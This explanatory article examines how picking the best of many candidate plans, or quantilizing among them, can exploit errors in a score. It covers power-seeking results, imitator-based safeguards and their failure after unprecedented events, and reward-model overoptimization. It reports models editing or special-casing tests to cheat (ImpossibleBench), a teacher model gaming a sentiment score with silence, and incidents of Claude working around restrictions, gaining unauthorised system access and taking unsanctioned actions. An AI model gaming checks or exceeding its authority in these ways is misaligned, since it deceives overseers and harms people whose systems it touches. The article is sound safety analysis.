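Officials and language models fall somewhere between the two kinds of player, because they propose actions but don't string them together at random. "Declare a public health emergency" is a five-word suggestion that stands for months of competent work by lawyers and ministers, so whoever proposes it has already done most of the work of choosing the outcome. The harmlessness of random button presses is therefore weak evidence that a capable proposer is harmless. Officials also mostly suggest things that health agencies have done before, rather than drawing evenly from every situation the agency could bring about, so the 99% figure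 is a poor guide to their lists as well.

The risk also depends on whether people discard useless proposals and ask for more. A model can look very safe when most of its proposals do nothing. Suppose 90% of a model's proposals are useless, 9% are useful and ordinary, and 1% are power-gaining. If staff throw out the useless ones and ask again until they have something worth scoring, one in ten of the proposals they keep will be power-gaining.

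### How a hand-picked list changes the count

The proposition also requires that each swap leave the candidate set unchanged, and a list written by hand can easily break this condition. If someone strikes the cherry from Pac-Man's list, swapping the ghost with the cherry would replace a listed ending with an unlisted one, so that swap no longer counts. Only the swap between ghost and apple is left, and the goals split evenly between death and survival.

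A list can also reverse the count. Suppose the health agency compares five final outcomes, of which four are modest and one involves lasting emergency powers. Each outcome ranks first in a fifth of the shuffles, so under full search of this list the goals favour a modest outcome by four to one. Averaged over the shuffles, the probability of choosing the powers is 20%, however many draws the agency makes. (This assumes that the outcomes really are final. An entry that lets the agency go on choosing afterwards adds its later options to the count.)

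This reversal is an application of the theorem, with the modest outcomes now as the larger group. The mathematics does not identify power. The tendency towards power came from the assumption that power makes many more outcomes available, and a list with only one of those outcomes removes that advantage. Turner and Tadepalli allow for something similar in systems that people can redirect among actions but not among final outcomes, which they consider less concerning but also less useful in practice.

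Still, four to one is a count of goals, and it deserves the same suspicion as the alarming counts. Thorstad argues that adding more crimes to a decent person's options does little to make that person a criminal. Similarly, adding harmless options to a list does little to prevent a harmful choice if the harmful option already scores best. If the agency scores actual infections and emergency powers give the lowest number, adding fifteen modest measures will leave the powers in first place unless one of those measures gives an even lower number. The longer list helps only if the agency samples from it instead of scoring every option. If the agency makes two draws, each equally likely to pick any option, the emergency powers come up 36% of the time with five options and about 10% of the time with twenty.

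Uncertain forecasts complicate the count further. Suppose Pac-Man can choose certain death or either of two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of the cherry, the other with the odds reversed. Two of the three options guarantee survival. But if death, the apple and the cherry score 10, 9 and 0 in some order, death is the best choice in four of the six possible orders. It wins when it scores 10, and also when it scores 9, because the better gamble is then worth only 7. The proposition doesn't apply here because swapping outcomes can't turn a certainty into a gamble. Most of a predictor's forecasts are gambles with different odds for each action, so counting the modest and power-gaining options on a list doesn't show which group more goals would favour.

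### Sources that prefer some candidates

Real sources also propose some candidates far more often than others. The proof for best-of-k requires each swap to leave the probabilities of the draws unchanged, which is guaranteed when every option is equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but don't prove, that their result for quantilizers also holds for some uneven sources, as long as every option in B is at least as probable as every option in A. That condition describes a source that favours the larger group, which in their examples keeps more options open, whereas a cautious official favours the smaller group.

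Suppose the source in the Pac-Man example proposes the ghost 80% of the time and each fruit 10% of the time. Death counts as the modest option here because it gives up everything that survival would allow. With two draws, the player dies with probability 96% if the ghost scores highest, 80% if it scores in the middle and 64% if it scores lowest. Death is now more likely than survival under all six goals.

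The average probability of survival now also depends on the number of draws. It is 20% with one or two draws, 26% with three and 51% with ten, and it approaches the 67% of full search as the draws increase. Each extra draw gives the rarer endings another chance to appear, and they can then be selected by their score. Yet ten draws from this source lead to survival less often than a single draw from a source that proposes all three endings equally often. So before the health agency decides whether to score five proposals or fifty, it needs to know who is writing them and how often those writers propose something like emergency powers.

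## What can be guaranteed when candidates come from a trusted source?

If the health agency knows how often its proposers suggest something like emergency powers, it can set an upper limit on its chance of choosing such a plan. The limit holds however badly the score reflects what people want.

### The n-fold bound

Let B be any set of actions that the agency wants to avoid, and let p be the probability that a single draw from the source distribution lands in B. Best-of-n can pick an action from B only if at least one of the n draws is in B. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so

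P(best-of-n picks from B) ≤ n · p.

A similar argument limits the expected amount of harm. Suppose each action's harm is zero or more. The chosen candidate's harm can't exceed the total harm of all n candidates, and the expected total is n times the expected harm of one draw. Choosing among n candidates therefore gives at most n times the expected harm of a single draw.

Neither argument depends on the score, so the bound holds whether an option wins because the score is wrong, as a change in reporting might, or because the option works, as emergency powers might. The draws don't have to be independent, so the bound still holds if the source repeats itself. But every draw must come from the source as it was before any selection. If the proposers see how their first ideas scored and revise them, the later ideas come from a different distribution, which may favour B much more.

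*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-n picks a given candidate, assuming that no two candidates have the same score. Let p now be the probability that a single draw is a particular plan, and let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that plan. All n draws score no higher than the plan with probability Fⁿ, and all n score lower with probability (F − p)ⁿ. Best-of-n picks the plan when no draw scores higher and at least one draw is the plan itself, which has probability Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ.

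If the plan outscores everything else, F is 1 and the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows its values for a power-gaining plan that the source proposes once in 10,000 draws.

| Draws | Ceiling from the bound | Actual chance of picking the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 100% | over 99.9% |

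The bound is almost exact for short lists and useless for lists of 10,000 draws or more. Plans with middling scores are much less likely to be picked. If half of all draws outscore the plan, best-of-10 picks it about twice in a million decisions, fifty times less often than a single draw would. The bound matters most for plans that score near the top, and Omohundro and Bostrom's argument gives a reason to expect power-gaining plans to be among them.

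Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on what the plan would do. Most agencies would accept a 0.1% chance of wasting a year's budget, but few people would accept the same chance of permanently losing the power to overrule the agency, especially if the agency makes a new choice every week.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) builds this kind of ceiling into the selection rule. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q, in proportion to the source's probabilities. With q = 1, it imitates the source. As q approaches 0, it approaches a full search over everything the source could propose.

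If q is 1/10, the quantilizer never picks an action from the bottom nine-tenths, and it picks each action in the top tenth ten times as often as the source proposes it. For any q, the quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the source to choose a given action. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to Taylor's work, states that the expected cost of relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of relying on the source, and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

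MIRI gives the example of an AI that has to reduce cancer rates and finds it can do so by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If this action is very unlikely in the source, a quantilizer will rarely choose it, however well it scores. A system that only has to do well enough might build an unrestricted maximiser to do the work, since that is a very effective way of doing well enough. A quantilizer could also build one, but the probability that it does is at most 1/q times the probability in the source.

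Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best possible rule if people know very little about the costs that the score leaves out. Suppose the agency knows only that the hidden cost of an action is never negative and that it averages at most k across the source's proposals. In the worst case, all of this cost falls on a single action a. If the source proposes a with probability D(a), then a cost of k/D(a) on that action alone brings the average to exactly k. A rule that picks a with probability S(a) then has an expected cost of

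k · S(a)/D(a).

The worst case for any rule is therefore the action whose probability it raises by the largest factor. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, a rule must keep S(a) at or below D(a)/q for every action. The rule with the highest expected score within that limit gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next one, until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is a quantilizer, and its expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q.

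This also shows the problem with rules that settle on a single action. If the source spreads its proposals over millions of possible actions, each one is very rare, so choosing any of them with certainty raises its probability by an enormous factor. *When to use quantilization*, a post on an AI safety forum, points out that systems that maximise a weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour have the same problem, because they also tend to settle on one fixed action, which might do unlimited hidden harm.

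A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same ceiling as best-of-n, and so the same worst-case guarantee, but its actions score higher on average, as Taylor's theorem implies. With n = 10, the quantilizer always picks from the top tenth of the source distribution, so its choice is at the 95th percentile on average. Best-of-10 averages the 91st percentile, and about 35% of the time none of its ten draws is in the top tenth.

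This efficiency is a disadvantage when the best-scoring plan is the dangerous one. Suppose the source proposes that plan once in 10,000 draws. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 picks it 10% of the time, against 9.5% for best-of-1,000. At q = 1/10,000 the plan fills the whole top fraction, so the quantilizer always picks it, against 63% of the time for best-of-10,000. Best-of-n is also easier to run, because a quantilizer needs to know where its top fraction begins. To choose from the top tenth, an agency would have to draw a large batch of candidates, perhaps a thousand, and pick at random among the best hundred.

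### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

Taylor's guarantee depends on how much hidden damage the source's proposals do on average. *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a teacher who may forget to mention some mistakes when writing instructions, but shouldn't be making those mistakes all the time. If officials' proposals do little hidden damage on average, a mild selection among them can't do much either.

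That inference fails if hidden effects can also be good, because good and bad effects may cancel out in the average. Suppose one in ten of the officials' plans has an unscored benefit worth 90, such as restoring trust in vaccines, and each of the other nine does unscored harm worth 10. The average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful plans score higher, a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them every time and loses 10, even though ten times the average hidden effect is zero.

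Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, worked out which guarantees hold under different limits on hidden effects. If hidden benefits can't exceed c, the quantilizer's guarantee is lower by c(1 − q)/q. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the source has any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full search, depending on the numbers. *When to use quantilization* describes unlimited effects in both directions as the realistic assumption for a fully autonomous system, whose actions could do enormous good or harm. It leaves open whether some narrower but still useful tasks meet Taylor's assumption.

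The bound on probabilities limits how often the system picks a given kind of plan. It avoids this weakness because it involves no average in which benefits could offset harms. An agency that mainly wants to avoid lasting emergency powers can use this bound without knowing anything about the hidden effects of its other plans.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games. In each, the system received a score that differed from the result that counted.

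| Game | Recordings of human play | Score the system received | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car was | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leaned forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

For each game, Carey ranked the recordings by the score and trained small neural networks to imitate only the best of them, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. For comparison, another network imitated all the recordings, and a reinforcement learning agent learned by trial and error to get the highest score it could. This agent exploited the score in all three games. Its car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of heading for the finish, its robot leaned forward until it fell over, and its pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where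 it could bounce indefinitely.

The quantilizers achieved better true results than this agent in every game, but they rarely improved on a network that imitated all the human recordings. The only large improvement was in Hopper, where the quantilizer with q = 0.01 copied roughly the best 38 of the 3,835 recordings. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only game that met Taylor's assumption, because the hidden part of its true score could only be a penalty. Carey notes that the networks saw only a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to them. The experiments support the claim that staying near human behaviour avoids the worst exploits, but they give little evidence that selecting among human behaviours improves results much further.

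### How much choice is a few bits?

One critic on an AI safety forum has argued that quantilizers restate an old idea, and that a quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only log₂(1/q) bits. For q = 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits, enough to choose among about 1,000 options.

Suppose a quantilizer keeps only the top-scoring fraction q = 1/2ᵇ of strategies, while a perfect optimiser can choose any strategy that fits in b bits. There are about 2ᵇ such strategies, so the best one makes up about 1/2ᵇ of the total. The quantilizer therefore has to pick that strategy or one that scores equally well, so it does at least as well as the optimiser.

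The other half of the argument uses a numbered list of random strategies, which a computer can regenerate as needed. About one in 2ᵇ of them belongs to the top 1/2ᵇ, so the first of these should appear around position 2ᵇ. Writing down its position takes about b bits. The optimiser can therefore name a strategy as good as the quantilizer's typical choice, and may find a better one. The critic concluded that researchers should reject quantilizers too, since they had already judged limits on an AI's output to be an unsatisfactory safeguard.

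The two halves hold only up to a constant number of extra bits, because the optimiser must also describe the list and how to use it. That description could easily take a hundred bits, while a 0.1-quantilizer's selection amounts to only 3.3 bits. The equivalence therefore has little practical meaning for mild selection.

It also concerns scores, not harm. The argument assumes that the probability of a strategy depends on how briefly someone could describe it, and "take control of whatever affects the score" is a short description, but cautious officials might hardly ever propose it. For a trusted source, the relevant measure is how rare a plan is among its proposals. Selecting a plan that officials suggest once in 10,000 times takes about 13.3 bits. Keeping the top tenth of proposals supplies 3.3 of those and leaves 10 to chance, which gives odds of about 1 in 1,000, the same 0.1% as in the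 table for ten draws. An optimiser with a 14-bit output doesn't need that chance if one of its 14-bit messages names the plan.

So the protection comes from the trusted source. The critic is right that having few options isn't safe in itself, because even a choice between two can do harm if one of them is harmful.

### Does an imitator inherit the trust?

Officials can write ten proposals themselves, but the obvious way to get ten thousand is to use a model that imitates the officials. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, suggests training a language model on human writing, asking it how a good person would accomplish a task, and keeping the best of many answers.

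The post finds two problems with this. First, a text that begins with a good person's intentions may continue with the plan of someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable author produces better plans, but also more dangerous ones. Second, drawing more samples turns up more unlikely text, some of which might be written by a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer built this way is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replies that the more serious weakness is that the training data may not be safe.

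Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that an imitator can be a poor safeguard even when the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy. They study systems that use reinforcement learning to pursue a score but must stay close to an imitator. Closeness is measured by KL divergence, in units called nats. For example, switching to a behaviour the imitator would show once in 22,000 times adds about 10 nats of divergence.

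Training makes an imitator close to people in one direction only. It learns to give a reasonable probability to everything people do, but it remains too uncertain to give zero probability to everything they would never do. Suppose officials would never propose suspending the legislature. Their own p is zero, so the ceiling, n times p, is also zero. If the imitator puts the probability at 1 in 10,000, the ceiling for best-of-1,000 rises to 10%. Cohen and colleagues prove that a system can be arbitrarily close to an imitator, and the imitator arbitrarily close to the people, while the system remains infinitely far from the people.

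Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every hypothesis about people's behaviour that a computer program could express and gives more weight to shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave exactly as they have so far until some unprecedented event happens, and from then on do whatever gets the highest score. Until the event, it makes the same predictions as the ordinary hypothesis that people will keep behaving as they have, so no earlier observation can count against it. It gets less weight only because its program is longer, and each extra bit halves the weight. If the addition takes 20 bits, the imitator still gives it about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis. A system that pursues the score can wait for the event, incur a single penalty for switching, and then behave very unlike a human indefinitely.

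This penalty depends mainly on how short a program can describe the score and the event, and very little on how much training data the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the penalty extremely slowly. Developers of self-driving cars face a practical version of this problem, as unprecedented road conditions keep turning up despite enormous datasets. For a health agency, the first outbreak of an unknown disease would be such an event, and it is also when emergency powers would be most useful.

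This kind of switch is unlikely when the list of plans is short. Picking the best of ten complete plans shifts the choice by less than 2.3 nats, while a switch that requires 20 bits needs a shift of nearly 14 nats. It would take around a million plans to have a good chance of seeing one. The theorem is much more worrying for systems that select very strongly, or that can spread the shift over a long series of actions.

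Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student talking with a teacher. The teacher was a second system that started out behaving identically to Mixtral and was then trained by reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound positive, as scored by a small sentiment model. The researchers limited how far the teacher's behaviour could diverge from Mixtral's over a whole conversation, to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

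The teacher learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the sentiment model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because Mixtral also assigned a high probability to continued silence once the conversation had fallen silent. When another language model compared the conversations, it rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 10-nat version 85% of the time and above the 20-nat version 89% of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real training conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher stayed within 10 nats of the imitator but moved more than 10 nats from human behaviour.

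This illustrates the first failure, since the teacher exploited a bad score and gained no power by doing so. Cohen and colleagues also say that the systems they trained were too weak to show the failure in their theorem. But the experiment does confirm that an imitator can make it easy to get simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose three models give a 30%, 25% and 20% chance that officials propose longer clinic hours, and a 0.1%, 0.01% and zero chance that they propose suspending the legislature. The imitator uses 20% for the first and zero for the second. Its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that it hands the choice to a person.

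If the true description of the officials is in the set, this imitator never proposes anything more often than they do. The n-fold bound then applies to the officials themselves, and a plan they would never propose has zero probability of being proposed, however many candidates the agency draws. An earlier theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the true description stays in the set if it was among the hypotheses at the start, and that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knew how to build a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, though they are reluctant to rely on it where catastrophe is possible. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's authors, has since put more emphasis on the guardrail in the honest-predictor design of 2026, which doesn't rely on the proposer being safe.

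### Current models as sources

A health agency that wanted thousands of proposals today would probably get them from a commercial language model. Developers first train these models to imitate text, then train them by reinforcement learning, so the models have already undergone a good deal of selection on a score before the agency draws its first candidate. The n-fold bound does not account for this earlier selection.

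In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often such models break their instructions to get a good result. They altered the automatic tests for programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, and told each model to follow the description and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. A program that followed the description could not pass, so any model that passed had broken its instructions. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised a test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or that returned values that counted as equal to anything a test compared them with.

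OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects when one test had a wrong answer, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of self-contained programming problems where one test had a wrong answer. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently, but even 2.9% is about 290 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

The rates also varied greatly with the circumstances. On the self-contained problems with contradictory tests, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, letting the model stop and flag the task for a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A model therefore has no single p, so an agency would have to measure p with its own instructions, on its own kind of problem, and again whenever either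 changed.

Selection could undo much of the improvement. Suppose that a model cheats in 9% of runs, that only cheats pass, and that the agency keeps the best of ten runs. If the runs are independent, the agency ends up with a cheat 61% of the time. If the model always cheats on the same 9% of tasks and never on the rest, the figure stays at 9%. Zhong and colleagues also found that letting models resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The n-fold bound doesn't cover this kind of revision, because failure changes what the model proposes next.

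Trust in a source has to be about specific outcomes. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, assume only that people can be relied on to avoid the particular outcomes in question. Similarly, a model that often cheats on tests, which is a score error, might still almost never propose a plan that gains power.

Models have also exceeded their authority in the real world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or used real websites in ways nobody had intended. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Its *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a more serious case, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In a minority of runs, the model took unsanctioned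 actions that affected real people and organisations. Nobody had selected these runs from a larger batch for their high scores, so a source can produce harmful actions even before best-of-n selection makes them more likely.

To use the bound, an agency needs good evidence that p is small, which takes a lot of testing. If it draws about 30,000 proposals and finds no power-gaining plan among them, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If its reviewers recognise only half of such plans, it needs about 60,000. Review is usually imperfect. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, language models checking the software projects for cheating caught between 42% and 65% of it.

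Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard it is to find rare events even in a company's own records. A search of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A set of transcripts mistakenly left out of that search contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring but meaningless rate, because the first stage of the scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for possible internet access, and a model without access cannot break into other systems. The health agency would face the same difficulty if it tested its proposer on ordinary weeks, when hardly anyone would ask for emergency powers.

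## How does picking the best of n samples exploit errors in the score?

The n-fold bound limits how often best-of-n can pick a given kind of bad plan, however wrong the score is. The agency can't use the bound to predict how good its usual choice will be, because that depends on the errors in the score. A search for the highest score tends to find options whose scores are too high.

### The winner usually disappoints

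Suppose the health agency has ten possible vaccination campaigns, each of which would prevent 30,000 infections. The predictor's forecasts are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5,000. The agency picks the campaign with the highest forecast, which will be about 37,700 on average. The campaign then prevents only 30,000 infections and looks like a failure, even though none of the forecasts was biased.

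Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected overestimate, measured in standard deviations of the error, depends only on the number of options. It is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly because very large normal errors are rare.

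The optimizer's curse also occurs when errors aren't normally distributed. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves this by comparing the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's forecast is at least as high as the best option's forecast, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero if the forecasts are unbiased.

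The expected overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with evenly spaced true values. If each gap is as large as a typical error, the best option is picked 73% of the time and the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54. If each gap is three times as large, the best option is picked 98% of the time and the overestimate is 0.07. The original paper gave much lower overestimates because of a simulation mistake, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed.

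The curse comes from errors that differ between options. Errors that affect every option equally don't change which one is picked. For example, if the predictor underestimates how contagious this year's flu is, it may misjudge all ten campaigns by the same amount and still rank them correctly.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each forecast towards what the agency would have expected beforehand, and to move less reliable forecasts further. Suppose that plans of this kind have an average value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One plan has a forecast of 2 and a typical error of 0.5, and another has a forecast of 3 and a typical error of 2. The adjusted values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the agency should prefer the first plan. If all the forecasts were equally reliable, the adjustment would lower the agency's expectations without changing its choice.

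### When more samples make the choice worse

A disappointing winner can still be a better choice than a random plan. Suppose true values and errors are both normal and independent of each other, with variances σ² and τ². If a plan scores u above average, its true value is on average

σ² / (σ² + τ²) · u

above average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this identity and point out that true value must then keep rising with the score. If errors vary as much as true values do, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The overestimate grows with every extra draw, but so does the true value.

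A decline requires a different pattern of errors. The table compares three invented cases, in which ordinary plans have an average true value of about 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the first, every score has a normally distributed error of the same typical size. In the second, most scores are exact, but one plan in 1,000 gets an enormous overestimate that is unrelated to its true value and varies in size from plan to plan. The third is the same as the second, except that the overestimated plans are all harmful, with a true value of −5.

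| Draws | Normal errors | Rare enormous errors | Rare enormous errors on harmful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −5.00 |

With 100 draws, the last two columns look fine. With 10,000, the system almost certainly draws at least one overestimated plan and picks the one with the largest error, so the extra draws only find errors in the score.

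*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of the second case for heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A plan can reach a very high score through a very high true value, a very large error, or some of each. If large errors are much more common than equally large true values, errors account for nearly all the highest scores. As the required score keeps rising, the average true value of qualifying plans falls back to the average for the source. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the average true value instead rises without limit.

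Both results assume that the errors are independent of true value. If so, best-of-n can't do worse on average than a single draw, even with heavy tails, because a better plan scores higher, all else being equal, and selection can't favour bad plans. For selection to do worse than a single draw, as in the table's last column, the score must overestimate bad plans the most.

Selection can also fail without heavy tails if the error depends on an option's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones. The score is right on average at every level of true value, but nearly all the highest scores go to middling options whose errors happen to raise them, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually gains nothing. A predictor might behave like this if its forecasts were accurate for well-studied measures but were guesses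 for obscure ones that would achieve little.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source reward models, which are language models trained to score answers by how much people would like them. One scored random strings of text, and the other scored both random strings and answers written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. A targeted search for strings with extreme scores found none that would make heavy tails a practical problem. The best string was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The tests covered only two fairly small models, and light-tailed scores don't strictly prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think future scores could well have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in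 the real world.

Putting a ceiling on the score does little to stop best-of-n from exploiting errors. The rule uses only the order of the candidates, so compressing all the scores into a narrow range leaves the choice unchanged unless it creates ties. A ceiling can also hide large differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. If the agency capped each outcome at 200,000 infections before averaging, a pandemic would count as no worse than a bad flu season.

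### Errors in plans nobody has tried

A predictor is likely to make its largest errors on unusual actions, because it has few records of what happened when people took them. Ordinary testing can easily miss these errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a score's quality by its average squared error on candidates drawn from the source, a common choice in theoretical work. Suppose the source proposes one particular plan once in 10,000 draws, and the score overestimates that plan by 10 points but is exact for everything else. The average squared error is only 0.01, the same as if every score were off by a tenth of a point. Yet best-of-10,000 would draw that plan at least once 63% of the time, and would then almost certainly pick it if true scores varied by only a point or two.

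Experience corrects only some of these errors. After a vaccination drive, the agency can count the infections and improve the predictor. It can't do this for the plans it rejected, so a forecast that was too pessimistic may stay wrong for years. The agency tests an overly optimistic forecast when it acts on it. If the forecast was about clinic hours, the result is a disappointing winter, but if it was about lasting emergency powers, the legislature has already given up those powers before the first real test.

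A long record of accurate forecasts also doesn't guarantee that the predictor will be accurate about the agency's next choice. If the agency has always compared five familiar measures, the record is evidence only of how well the predictor forecasts the effects of those five. Drawing 1,000 proposals from a language model would add actions with no record, and the selection rule would favour the ones that the predictor overestimated most.

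### Measuring the amount of selection

Researchers usually measure how hard best-of-n selects by its KL divergence from the source. To calculate this, they take the ratio of each action's probability after selection to its probability before, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the actions the system picks. The standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for 10 draws, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats, so selecting much harder soon requires far more draws.

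The formula comes from looking at each candidate's percentile in the source distribution, u, which lies between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which also gives the ratio of new to old probability. The average of its logarithm is

∫ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula is exact if the source never produces the same candidate twice and no two candidates have the same score. For a source with finitely many possible outputs, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula is only an upper bound. Its simplest example is a source that produces two outcomes equally often. Selection can at most pick the better one every time, which doubles its probability. The divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing with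 n.

The formula works well for long answers from a language model, because the model rarely writes exactly the same text twice. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With 1,000 draws and a δ of one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. The formula works badly for officials who keep proposing the same 20 measures. If those are equally likely, the true divergence can't exceed ln 20, or about 3 nats, however many proposals the agency collects.

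### The curve that rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured how true value changes as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, and most later work builds on their measurements. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true values.

A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the better answer in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. For each instruction, they then drew many answers, picked the one a proxy scored highest, and checked its gold score.

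The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. They settled on this form using up to 1,000 draws per instruction, then tested it with up to 60,000. The curve still fitted, which makes it more convincing than a formula chosen after the fact.

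The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and takes about 147 draws.

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

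Ten draws give 83% of the largest possible gain. Past its peak, the gain declines slowly and wouldn't return to zero until d = 4, which would take about 24 million draws. With a larger β, both the peak and the return to zero would come much sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the law to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α. They attribute most of the βd² term to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy might learn to reward length and then give high scores to absurdly long answers. Because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues similarly think that the decline comes from errors that depend on true value.

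Single cases can be messy, as with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single draw produced a ramble about mussels. The best of ten was "A sponge", and the best of 100 described a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score than the sponge. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model rated above the sponge, though most people would probably disagree. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second error, between the gold score and what people want, which their experiment can't measure.

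Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection could go further before it did damage. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved a proxy substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

The size of the model writing the answers mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

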